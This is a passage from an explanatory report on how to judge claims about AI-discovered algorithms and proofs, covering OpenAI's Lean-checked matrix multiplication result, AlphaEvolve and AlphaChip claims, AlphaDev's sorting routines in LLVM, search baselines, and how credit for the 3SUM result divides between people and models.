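*A*(*P*₁ − *zP*₂) + *zA*(*P*₂ − *zP*₃) + … + *z*^(*c*−1)*A*(*P*_*c* − *zP*_(*c*+1)) = *AP*₁ − *z*^*c* *AP*_(*c*+1).

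If *c* is large enough, the two products on the right don't overlap, so a reader can read off *AP*₁ and then find the others one by one. This alone saves nothing, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But a larger *c* leaves a gap between the two products, and Pass fits part of another product into that gap, generalizing a trick from OpenAI's proof. A reader can verify the algebra without knowing anything about the model.

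These papers all build on OpenAI's ideas, so they are not independent discoveries. But several specialists rewrote the main construction and would probably have found any error in it. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the construction's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. Their proof applies only to this method, and the November manuscript was needed to rule out a lower exponent by any other method.

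Confidence in the November half comes from Lean. Maier explains that OpenAI prepared the theorem for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the stated theorem from Lean's three standard axioms. A person still has to read the statement, and Maier did. The statement covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, with each operation counting as one step, and it puts the exponent at 9/4 over every field. It leaves out division, which the manuscript allows. This makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without a worse exponent.

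On November 30, Maier knew of no independent run of the proof. Five days later, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported one. The auditors rebuilt the proof's 257,771 lines without running any of OpenAI's build scripts, and two separately written checkers accepted it. The auditors found no placeholders for missing proofs and no extra axioms. The manuscript cites companion papers for one of its theorems, but the Lean version includes proofs of the results it needs.

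The audit also extended the result. The manuscript implies that a logic circuit that tests whether all the entries in a list are different must have a number of gates that grows faster than the list's length. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only a special kind of network, so the auditors wrote and checked a translation from ordinary circuits. They could do this because OpenAI had released the proof files, although the model was still private.

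Most of OpenAI's other mathematical results have no Lean proof. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems on October 6. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had been formalized in Lean. They make up 0.4% of the collection, but that figure counts only errors found within a day. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the groups, chosen for their prominence, and labels 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result, though Xie didn't run the proofs. An assessor should check the status of each result separately, because the evidence ranges from very strong to much weaker.

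OpenAI also disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If a group counts as one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. Davis wanted this kind of total for AlphaEvolve.

### Google's figures and its customers' figures

Google measured AlphaEvolve's infrastructure gains internally. It published the formula for its scheduling rule, so outsiders can try it on records from other data centers. But the 0.7% gain depends on Google's machines, its mix of jobs and its previous scheduling rule, and outsiders have none of these. The 23% speedup of the Gemini kernel is even harder to test because the kernel and the experts' rule it was compared with are both private.

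In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues often give less detail. They report that AlphaEvolve proposed an efficient circuit that is now part of Google's next AI chips, but they don't say how much time, power or area it saves. They also report gains at five companies that used the system.

| Company | Reported gain | Baseline | Other missing details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Training twice as fast, with better quality | Not described | Model size, hardware, measure of quality |
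| Substrate, a chip manufacturer | "Multi-fold" speedup in simulating how light prints circuits | Not described | The speedup itself, size of the simulations |
| FM Logistic | 10.4% better routing | Earlier "heavily optimized" solutions | The earlier method, the routes |
| WPP, an advertising company | 10% gain in accuracy | "Competitive" manual optimization | The data, and whether 10% means percentage points |
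| Schrödinger | About 4 times faster training and use of force fields | Not described | The models, the hardware |

The update includes no code for any of the five.

Without a baseline, nobody outside Klarna can tell whether its original program was well tuned. Correcting one bad setting can sometimes double training speed, as it did with AdamW. "Training speed" is also ambiguous. If it means data processed per second, and the model also learns more from the same data, the time to reach the old quality may have fallen by more than half. If it means the time to reach a given quality, the doubling may already include the gain in quality.

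Google offers AlphaEvolve to businesses through its cloud service, so it has a commercial reason to report successes, and the update doesn't mention any customers for whom the system failed. Still, the companies let Google use their names, and their own engineers would know if the claims were false. The testimonials are decent evidence that AlphaEvolve did something useful for these five companies, but they are poor evidence of how large the gains were and even weaker evidence of what the next customer can expect.

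### The AlphaChip dispute

Outsiders have argued for years about another Google system, one that designs chip layouts, without all the evidence they need. Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie presented it in *Nature* in 2021. The system places a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memory, one at a time. It learns by trial and error from a score based mainly on wire length and crowding. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google later released part of the code as Circuit Training.

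Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked for about a year to reproduce the method from that code and the paper, while in contact with Google. *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports two other critics' conclusions from their results. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, compared the average wiring that different methods needed on 18 chips, with the result for RePlAce, the best academic tool, set to 1.

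| Method | Wiring relative to RePlAce |
|---|---|
| RePlAce | 1.00 |
| NTUplace, two versions | 1.01 and 1.04 |
| Feng shui | 1.13 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.17 |
| Google's method, as rerun in San Diego | 1.35 |

Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones, also did better than Google's method. Madden said the gap was consistent with a leaked paper by Satrajit Chatterjee, a former Google engineer.

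Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist who had written a detailed critique of the *Nature* paper, focused on running time. In the San Diego results, Google's method took 32.31 hours to place the macros, simulated annealing took 12.5 hours, and a commercial tool from Cadence took three minutes. Markov concluded that Google's method "doesn't produce better solutions than what was known before".

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not tested the method as published. The system is supposed to train on other chips before it lays out a new one, and the team had skipped this *pre-training*. By Google's count, the team had also used half as many GPUs as Google and a twentieth as many of the processes that generate practice layouts. If pre-training and extra computing help as much as Google says, both the wiring score and the 32 hours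 came from a weaker version of the system.

This is a serious objection, but Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time, so the team would have had to collect chips to train on and pre-train the model itself. The objection also doesn't explain the whole difference in speed, because six hours is 120 times as long as three minutes, although the two figures come from different chips and machines.

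In September 2024 Google named the system AlphaChip and released a pre-trained model. Dean wrote that AlphaChip's "superhuman chip layouts are used in hardware around the world". The release let outsiders test Google's argument about pre-training, but it included no results on public benchmarks. Communications of the ACM asked Google for some and received none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said that nobody could call the claims wrong, but that Google could have published the evidence.

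The critics also complained about the starting point. Google's researchers had used a commercial tool to make an initial placement, which they didn't disclose in the original paper. In an addendum in *Nature*, they reported an experiment meant to show that the initial placement made little difference. A reader's comment under the magazine article objects that the experiment used one new chip that was only about 24% full, and that a bad layout may be hard to produce on a chip with so much free space. The San Diego team had found that the initial placement mattered a good deal.

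The San Diego results are good evidence that the code Google had released, without pre-training, couldn't match established tools on the chips tested. They are much weaker evidence about a pre-trained system working on Google's own chips. Wiring is also only a proxy for power, speed and area, which Google's claim was about. Google's use of the layouts suggests that they are good enough to manufacture, but a commercial tool might have produced better ones. A fair test would run the pre-trained model with the computing resources Google recommends, run the best commercial tools on the same public chips, and compare the power, speed and area of the finished designs.

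### What open versions of AlphaEvolve can confirm

Several groups have built open systems that work like AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested their system on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's benchmark. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five and set new records on two, including packing 32 circles into a square. It did substantially worse on a group of problems called autocorrelation inequalities. Using only Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that anyone can download, it beat AlphaEvolve on both problems about packing circles into a square, at about a tenth of the cost of leading commercial models.

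Code evolution can reach some of AlphaEvolve's results without Google's private software. Assumpção and colleagues had only AlphaEvolve's published scores, so their comparison can't show how much computation it needed or how often it failed. The open systems also had an advantage, because their developers already knew which scores were possible.

Open versions of AlphaEvolve can't confirm Google's infrastructure figures, because that would require Google's programs and workloads. They can only make such gains more plausible, as OpenEvolve did when it produced a program for balancing load across a model's experts that beat a leading laboratory's private one.

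An open version's failure is much weaker evidence about a claim than its success. Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with the same language model and budget, and CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems. The systems differed only in how they organized the search, so if one fails at a task, another may still succeed, and so may AlphaEvolve. Google's objection to the San Diego tests would apply here too.

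### What a company could release

A company can keep its system private and still let outsiders test it on problems they choose. Madden could send Google a set of public chip designs, and Google could send back only the finished layouts. Anyone could then measure the wiring without seeing the model. If outsiders chose the chips after Google had finalized its system, Google couldn't have tuned the system to them.

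Claims about a private kernel are hard to verify mainly because the baseline and the workload are secret. The company could time the kernel against a named version of a public library as well as against its own earlier code. Outsiders could then run that library and check whether the library's reported time is reasonable. The company could also publish the input sizes and how often each occurs, or artificial inputs with similar statistics to the real ones.

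Klarna could publish two curves of model quality against training time, one from before the change and one from after, scaled so that the original run ends at 1 on both axes. Readers could then see whether training took half as long to reach the same quality, without learning anything about the model's size or cost.

A company that can't let its program and data leave the premises could invite an outside engineer to test the program on site under a confidentiality agreement. The engineer would choose the test inputs, tune the baseline, time both programs, and publish the speedup with the test conditions. This is weaker evidence than released code because outsiders would still have to trust one person's account. It is more convincing if the company agrees before the test that the engineer may publish the result even if they find no speedup.

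## Adoption and survival in real software as evidence

When maintainers accept an AI-found change into widely used software, users test it for years, on inputs and machines that no assessor would think to try, whereas an outside engineer's test lasts a few days. Maintainers also have to deal with the trouble if the change is bad, so they have a good reason to refuse one that brings them little. When Klauser's rewrite of the sort function in LLVM's C++ library slowed the sorting of short lists in 2024, eaeltsin (2024), one of the people affected, wrote that "our internal releases are blocked" and asked for a quick reversal, which came the same day.

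Adoption is weaker evidence when a company adopts its own results. Google loses money if a bad scheduling rule runs in its data centers, so it has a reason to be careful, but it also gains publicity from every AlphaEvolve result it deploys. Even a neutral maintainer's approval shows only that a change was worth having, not how large the gain is.

A refusal is also hard to interpret, because maintainers turn down good changes that cause practical problems. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, justine (2023) measured Google's vqsort at 1,155 megabytes per second, about four times the speed of the sort function in justine's own C library. The library kept its slower function because it takes only 181 bytes, while vqsort adds 24 kilobytes to a program. LLVM's maintainers withdrew another sorting optimization from release 16, according to the project's commit history, because some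 users' comparison functions broke the rules of C++. The optimization itself followed those rules, but it could make these users' programs read memory outside the list.

### How AlphaDev's routines got into LLVM

AlphaDev's short sorting routines have one of the best public records of any AI-found code. Gelmi submitted the patch, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, on January 24, 2022, and LLVM merged it on April 8, more than a year before Google DeepMind published the research. Gelmi told the reviewers that reinforcement learning had generated the routines, but there was no publicity yet to sway their decision.

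The routines are *branchless*. At each branch in an ordinary sort, the processor predicts which instructions to run next, and a wrong prediction slows it down. A branchless routine avoids this by always running the same instructions and using each comparison to select which value to keep.

The reviewers found cases where the new code didn't help. One noticed poor results for lists of four items. Gelmi explained that those benchmarks sorted the same arrangement repeatedly, which let the processor predict correctly every time, and that the routine did very well on random lists. The same reviewer suggested covering more types, so Gelmi tested numbers wrapped in a type that allows missing values. On an ARM processor, the new code took 14% longer to sort four of these. Gelmi also expected it to be slower than the old code when comparing two items is slow, because it makes more comparisons on average.

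The final patch used the new routines only for plain numbers stored next to each other in memory, and only with a simple "less than" or "greater than" comparison. With those limits, the maintainer Louis Dionne called the change "a no-brainer". The review took 74 days and narrowed the claim. Of the 526 lines the patch added or removed, 382 were in tests and only 122 were in the sort itself.

### How much of the surviving code is AlphaDev's

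In a recent version of LLVM's source file for sorting, about 71 of the 955 lines hold the branchless routines for three, four and five items and the two small helper functions they call. The steps for moving items are the same as in the 2022 patch.

The first helper puts two items in order, which is standard. AlphaDev's discovery is in the second, which sorts *x*, *y* and *z* when *y* and *z* are already in order. It works like this:

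1. Let *t* be the smaller of *x* and *z*, and put the larger in the third position.
2. Compare *t* with *y*. The smaller one belongs in the first position and the other in the second.
3. If *t* is smaller than *y*, leave the first position alone. Otherwise, put *y* there.

A programmer would normally copy *t* into the first position in step 3. The copy is unnecessary because *z* is never smaller than *y*, so if *t* is smaller than *y*, it must be the original *x*, which is already in the first position. Leaving it out saves one machine instruction, and Justine identifies this as AlphaDev's whole discovery for three items.

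The routine for three items uses the shortcut once and the routine for five uses it three times. The routine for four doesn't use it and consists of five ordinary compare-and-swap steps. The routines for three, four and five items make 3, 5 and 9 comparisons, which mathematicians had long known to be the minimum for sorts with a fixed sequence of steps. So the new idea in the surviving code is a single shortcut in one helper function.

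People did the rest of the work on the code. AlphaDev searched for machine instructions, but Gelmi's patch is in C++, so the user's compiler chooses the final instructions and may not produce the exact program AlphaDev found. Gelmi's first version covered only whole numbers, and a reviewer's question led to the extension to decimals. Klauser's 2024 rewrite renamed the routines and made the helpers return whether they had moved anything. Gelmi submitted all the lines of the original patch together, so the history doesn't show which ones came directly from the search.

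Humans also wrote the rest of the sort, including a change that probably mattered more for long lists. *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022) proposed a branchless way to split a long list into smaller and larger items, and reported up to 50% better performance on numbers. Kutenin (2024) recalled that when Google installed the first version of branchless splitting, the improvement across its machines was 10 to 15%, much less than in small benchmarks.

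### In the source but not in use

For more than a year, AlphaDev's routines were probably in LLVM's library without running in the most common case, an ordinary sort of a list of numbers.

The library decided whether to use branchless code by checking the comparison function against an approved list. In the code that Klauser replaced in August 2024, that list contained a *reference* to the standard "less than" function, while the default sort supplied the function itself. C++ treats these as different types, so the check failed and the library used the older routines. The mismatch also turned off the branchless splitting of long lists.

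The regression probably dates from Klauser (2023), a cleanup of the comparison code that LLVM merged on June 6, 2023, within days of Google DeepMind's announcement of AlphaDev. Kutenin wrote in October 2024 that "we missed the regression from the last year by accident", which fits that date. If so, the AlphaDev routines ran by default for about 14 months after LLVM merged them, then went unused for almost 15.

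Klauser's rewrite, at issue in the 2024 dispute, reactivated the short routines and the splitting method together, so the reported slowdowns don't show which of the two was responsible. LLVM removed the rewrite on September 20 and restored it on October 30. LLVM's recent source selects the branchless code for default sorts of numbers.

The loss went unnoticed for a long time, which suggests that few users depended on the gain or that few were measuring it. Someone who had checked only that AlphaDev's code was still in the file would have wrongly concluded that it was saving time.

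Attempts to extend the use of the routines have had less success. Ashouri (2024) proposed using them for pointers and simple data structures as well as numbers. Klauser had objected that comparing such items can take arbitrarily long, and the recent source still limits the routines to numbers. justine translated them into C and tried them in a different sort function, which handled 255 megabytes per second with them and 275 without. The result gave justine no reason to adopt them in a rival library, though it came from one test on one processor, and the surrounding sort was much simpler than LLVM's.

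### AlphaEvolve's deployments at Google

Nobody outside Google can trace AlphaEvolve's changes in this way. The May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues describes the system as a "core component" of Google's infrastructure but gives no installation dates. Of the changes in the table, only the scheduling rule has a known time in service, which comes from Google's announcement a year earlier.

| Change | Reported result | Known time in service |
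|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Over a year by May 2025 |
| Rules for merging files in the Spanner database | 20% less write amplification | Not given |
| Circuit in the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips | Size of the saving not given | Not given |
| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Found in two days instead of months | Not given, and no statement that they are in use |

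The scheduling rule has the strongest record. A rule that stranded machines or delayed important jobs would probably have caused visible trouble within a year. The 2026 update doesn't mention it, though, so there is no public confirmation that it is still running.

Spanner collects new data in files and later merges them, so it writes more data to storage than its users ask it to. Engineers call this *write amplification*. Merging less often is an easy way to reduce writing, but it can slow reading because there are more files to search. Without figures for reading speed, outsiders can't tell whether Spanner became cheaper to run overall.

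The TPU circuit is a different kind of evidence because Google can't undo it with an update once the chips are made. An error could ruin a generation of chips, so the engineers who accepted the circuit must have been very confident that it was correct. But their confidence came from checks before manufacture, not from years of use. Their decision to accept the circuit also doesn't show that it saves much.

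### Adoption in bulk

A single adopted change may be a lucky exception, so counts of many changes are useful. Google's paper *ECO* (2025) describes a system that searches the company's software for slow code patterns. It learns these patterns from engineers' past improvements, and a language model then writes similar fixes. Each fix goes through tests and code review, and Google measures its effect in production. By the time of the paper, engineers had accepted more than 6,400 changes, with a success rate in production above 99.5%. The average quarterly saving was equivalent to more than 500,000 processor cores, adjusted for differences between processors.

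ECO's accepted changes altered roughly 25,000 lines, or about four lines each. Small edits of a familiar type are easy to review and unlikely to break anything, so their success rate is weak evidence of how a new algorithm would fare. The savings figure is also Google's own measurement. Still, ECO is good evidence that AI can save a great deal of computing by applying known fixes in thousands of places, without discovering anything new.

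For open-source projects, the equivalent figure is the share of AI-written performance patches that maintainers merge. It needs to be read alongside the share that included timings, because a maintainer who merges a patch without them has judged the code acceptable but may never have checked that it is faster. The reasons for rejection matter too, since a project may close a patch because it duplicates other work or because nobody has time to review it.

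### A scale for adoption

An assessor can place a change on a scale with four levels. AlphaDev's routines show why each level needs its own check.

| Level | What it adds | AlphaDev's routines |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Reviewers thought the change correct and worth maintaining | April 2022 |
| On by default | Ordinary users run it without choosing to | Yes at first, probably not from June 2023 to August 2024, and yes in the recent source |
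| Running after a year | It has survived real inputs and other people's edits | Yes, though probably with a long gap |
| Copied by competitors | People with no stake in the result found it worth the effort | justine tried the routines and left them out |

The last level is the most convincing evidence for a public algorithm, but it can't apply to private code. For a company's internal system, the best available evidence is usually a dated statement that the change is still running.

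### How to search for reverts

An open-source project's history shows whether a change lasted. Most projects use Git, which writes "This reverts commit" and the change's identifier in the history when someone undoes a change. An assessor can search for that phrase with the first characters of the identifier, as in `git log --grep="This reverts commit d4ffccf"`. This search finds LLVM's September 2024 revert of Klauser's rewrite.

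The search should continue from there, because developers often restore a change after fixing it, usually with "Reapply" or "Reland" in the title. Restoring a change means reverting the revert, so the message may also contain the standard sentence, as in Klauser's commit of October 30. A match therefore doesn't always indicate a failure.

Some removals don't appear in such a search. LLVM removed the optimization with the memory problem from release 16 but kept working on it in the main version, so the assessor has to check the release that people install. Later edits can also remove code without mentioning the original change. The command `git log -S"__partially_sorted_swap"` lists the commits that added or removed the name of the helper with AlphaDev's shortcut.

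None of these searches would have revealed the 2023 problem, when the routines stayed in the file but an edit elsewhere probably stopped the library from calling them. To rule that out, the assessor has to build a small program that sorts a list of numbers with the library's ordinary sort function, run it in a debugger, and see which routines run.

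## Dividing credit between the AI, its users and earlier research

A project's history records who submitted a change, but often not who thought of it. Knowing where the idea came from helps an assessor predict whether the same method will work on the next problem without the same people. If a gain came mostly from the model, another company can probably get similar gains by paying for access to it, but if the gain depended on a specialist who knew how to pose the problem, the company will need such a specialist too.

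### Who contributes what

| Contribution | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Novikov and colleagues picked parts of Google's software that run repeatedly |
| Writing the evaluator | The same team rounded matrix entries so that only exact solutions could pass |
| Restricting the search space | A user of AlphaEvolve marks the parts of a program that may change |
| Supplying ideas | The faster 3SUM algorithm uses an identity published in 1981 |
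| Running the search | A language model writes the candidates, and people set the prompt and the budget |
| Cleaning up the result | Gelmi submitted AlphaDev's sorting routines to LLVM as C++ code |

The amount of human steering varies widely, even within one company. Willison (2026) quotes prompts that Anthropic's researchers used when Claude Mythos found weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES encryption standard. The researchers remarked that the models tended to treat the task as impossible and so didn't try. They kept urging Claude on and told it not to change targets. By contrast, Claude found the 3SUM algorithm when it strayed from its assigned task with nobody steering it. That session used 16 million output tokens, according to Alman and Vassilevska Williams.

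### Two simple alternatives to code evolution

In code evolution, the search software that decides which earlier programs to show the model also contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured how much this software adds by comparing it with two much simpler methods.

The first, independent sampling, sends the model the same request many times (up to 2,000 in the mathematical tests) and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, asks for a batch of 20 programs. It then picks three at random from those that ran and includes them, with their scores, in the prompts for the next batch. After ten batches it starts again from scratch. Neither method favors high-scoring programs during the search, and each fits in a single Python file.

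| Task | Budget per method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 4, sequential sampling on 6 |
| Ten optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | Each simple method beat it on 8 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE, a system built for such competitions | Independent sampling matched or beat it on 2, sequential sampling on 6 |
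| Designing agents for math questions | About 50 to 90 evaluations | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve about equal |

ShinkaEvolve comes from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni was an intern, so the researchers had no obvious reason to make it look bad. They even adjusted some of its default settings for the mathematical problems, because without those changes it wasn't competitive with the simple methods.

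The three methods came close to a tie on those mathematical problems, with average ranks of 1.8 for sequential sampling, 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.3 for independent sampling. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the runs were expensive. On one of the nine problems, the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found 402 spheres and both sampling methods found 438, while AlphaEvolve had found 593. Something about Google's set-up clearly mattered, but nobody outside Google can tell whether it was the search software, a larger budget or better instructions. Search design can also matter when the model and budget are the same, as in the CodeEvolve tests.

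### The search space and the hints

Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search software. In the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine problems, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's version builds the function from four standard curves, and the search decides how much of each to use. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the previous record of 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical trouble. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation, which people designed, improved the number by roughly 20 times as much as the search had.

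The researchers also tried making a search space smaller. The circle-packing problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. When the researchers banned circles with a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at a total of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 for the best unrestricted packings. Three different searches ended at the same value, which suggests that they had all reached the limit of the restricted problem. At that point, only a new formulation can help. On the kissing problem, the methods were still far from the known record, so a better search could have helped.

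Hints in the prompt are another human contribution that is easy to overlook. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and a recommended software package for adjusting the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with a plain description of the task. Six runs are too few to establish that the hints helped, because even if they made no difference, four successes in six runs would divide this way about one time in five.

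The same hints lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A user who switches to other search software may therefore have to write new hints, which takes knowledge of both the problem and the software.

### Agent designs that fit a small test

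In the agent task, each method had to design a fixed series of language model calls to answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The search scored each design on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. The researchers then tested the winning designs on the 2025 questions.

Between the 2024 and 2025 questions, the accuracy of every automatically found design fell by more than 10%. A much simpler design, which asks the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5% and beat all the others on the 2025 questions. The 2025 questions are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. But when the researchers scored the automatically found designs ten times instead of three, their accuracy on the 2024 questions was also lower than first reported. The searches had largely picked designs that scored well by luck, just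 as a search with noisy timing picks programs that happened to run fast.

Gideoni and colleagues corrected much of this by rescoring the most promising designs from independent sampling with more repetitions before choosing one. The design they chose did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers. The model and the search method stayed the same, so the improvement came from the people who changed the scoring.

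A language model wrote every program in the study, including those from the simple methods, so the results don't show that the AI contributed little. They show that at these budgets, elaborate search software added little beyond what came from asking the model repeatedly. The study didn't cover Google's engineering problems, such as kernels and scheduling. Gideoni and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger budgets. They point to later work on proving theorems, in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Measuring the model's own contribution requires changing the model while keeping everything else the same, as Budanaz and colleagues did.

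### The unfinished notes behind 3SUM

The 3SUM result has an unusually detailed record of where its ideas came from. Its central step multiplies a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one, but computes only selected entries of the product. This step follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on Arnold Schönhage's 1981 identity, and skips every operation needed only for unwanted entries. Reductions from earlier papers then turn 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix task.

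Virginia Vassilevska Williams had thought of the same approach years before. In 2019 three other researchers published conjectures that would rule out faster methods for certain matrix products. She believed the conjectures were false and that skipping unneeded operations would refute them. She tried the approach with the identities behind the fastest matrix multiplication methods of the time, and her student Shyan Akmal then tried a few more identities, but none worked. Akmal wrote up the attempts in notes that nobody had touched since March 2023.

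In October 2026, after Claude's proof had appeared, Vassilevska Williams tested how close the notes had come. She gave two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper containing the conjectures. She asked the models to refute the conjectures using the approach in the notes and one of the two identities in Coppersmith's paper. Then she repeated the request without the notes. The models had no internet access in either case.

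| Material supplied | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and both papers | Succeeded in its only run (20 minutes) | Succeeded in its only run (27 minutes) |
| Both papers, no notes | Failed in three runs | Failed in three runs |

After the successful runs, a second prompt asked each model to apply the approach to a problem about finding triangles in networks. Fable took 31 minutes and Opus about 45. Known translations lead from that problem to 3SUM and shortest paths, so this essentially completed the result. Vassilevska Williams concluded that her group had needed only about another hour of Claude's time to reach the result, and that Anthropic's internal model had been unnecessary. She thought Claude could find the proof only because of the field's earlier work and intuitions.

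The experiment is good evidence that the notes helped. Both versions of the request included the right 1982 paper and differed only in the notes and the instruction to use them. If these had no effect, the chance that both successes would fall in the two runs with notes would be 1 in 28. That calculation assumes the two models are equally able, and there were few runs. Six failures without the notes are compatible with a success rate of almost 40% per run, so the public models might well have succeeded without them in a few more tries.

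The estimate of an hour is less convincing, because Vassilevska Williams wrote the prompts after reading the proof. She argues that they revealed nothing beyond the notes and a paper she already knew. But she knew many papers, and she chose the one with an identity that works. Her second prompt also asked about the triangle problem in the range where the method succeeds. In 2023 her group would have had to guess both the paper and the range, and each wrong guess would have taken more of Claude's time.

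Anthropic's internal model found the approach without the notes, so the notes were not essential. The published research deserves more credit, since the algorithm relies on Schönhage's identity, Coppersmith's method and decades of work on translating one problem into another. Experiments with prompts cannot measure this dependence, because the models learned the published literature in training. Human mathematicians also depend on earlier work, though they can usually say whose it was. Vassilevska Williams points out that a language model may use other people's ideas without attribution, so even its user may not know where an idea came from.

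People also did a lot of work after the discovery. Claude's original proof gave only a randomized algorithm, and Claude reinvented some steps that it could have cited. Alman and Vassilevska Williams removed the randomness, replaced the reinvented steps with published ones and added a version that answers queries one at a time. Karingula and Lovett then developed a simpler argument with weaker exponents, helped by a large group of AI agents (*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, 2026).

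Karingula and Lovett attribute the central idea to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who attribute the algorithm to Claude. Computational Complexity credits Anthropic. Later citations may name only the people who wrote up the work, so an assessor should look for the original description of how it was done.

### Finishing an abandoned idea

The same history also supports nearly the opposite conclusion, that the contribution was finding the identity that worked and completing the argument, while the earlier attempts only provided material to work from. The notes lay unused for more than three years, although Vassilevska Williams believes that several people in the field were close to the result. Many approaches look promising before anyone has carried them through, and most of them fail. Vassilevska Williams partly agrees, writing that no person pushed the idea hard enough and a machine did.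 She also thinks that with more time someone would inevitably have tried Coppersmith's paper, which is plausible but impossible to test now.

The two views lead to different practical advice, so an assessor doesn't have to decide who deserves the credit. A research group with half-finished ideas has a good reason to try public models on them, since an hour of running a model costs little compared with an hour of a specialist's time. A group without such ideas should expect more failures, and may need a stronger model or many more runs.

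A second team's success with its own system is better evidence that a result doesn't depend on particular people. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and then Anthropic released separate refutations of the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali followed with simpler proofs. Anthropic released its paper second, so its team may already have known that a refutation existed, which would have helped them find one.

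### Removing one contribution at a time

In an *ablation*, a tester removes one part of a setup, keeps everything else the same and reruns it. The table lists a replacement for each contribution.

| Contribution to remove | What to use instead |
|---|---|
| The choice of problem | Several problems picked at random from the same field |
| The evaluator and search space | Versions by someone who has only the task description and hasn't seen the result |
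| Hints in the prompt | A plain statement of the task |
| Notes and papers | Nothing, with internet access turned off |
| The search software | Independent requests to the same model, at the same total cost |
| The model | An older or cheaper one |
| Human clean-up | The program exactly as the AI produced it |

If the evaluator changes, the tester should still judge the final programs from both set-ups with the same test. Otherwise an easier evaluator could make the reduced set-up look better.

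The tester also needs enough runs. If the full set-up succeeds 90% of the time and the reduced one 30%, about a dozen runs of each will usually reveal the difference. If the reduced one succeeds 60% of the time, the tester needs nearly 40 runs of each. At $20 a run, the two experiments would cost about $500 and $1,500.

Removing one contribution at a time won't divide the credit into neat shares. If a model fails without the notes and also fails without Coppersmith's paper, each seems to deserve all the credit. If two hints contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to deserve any, even though removing both may make the model fail. The tester can detect such overlaps by also starting from the barest set-up and adding one contribution at a time.

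The model's training data should end before the result became public, or the model may have learned the answer in training. Partly for this reason, Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, months before Google announced AlphaEvolve.

A prospective buyer can test how much the system's results depend on the original team by having its own engineers use the system on their own problems without that team's help. If the engineers succeed on three problems out of ten, and the original team then succeeds on eight of the same ten with the same budget, the buyer should plan on a success rate of three in ten or include the cost of hiring people with the missing skills.

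## Whether engineers or conventional search would have found the same gain

Even a gain due entirely to the AI may be worth little if someone else would soon have found it. The value of a discovery is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If an existing method would have found the same program a month later, the AI contributed one month of savings, however large the speedup.

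The assessor can only estimate what would have happened without the AI. The best evidence comes from running conventional search on the same problem and from finding out how hard engineers had already tried to improve the algorithm.

### Where autotuners stop

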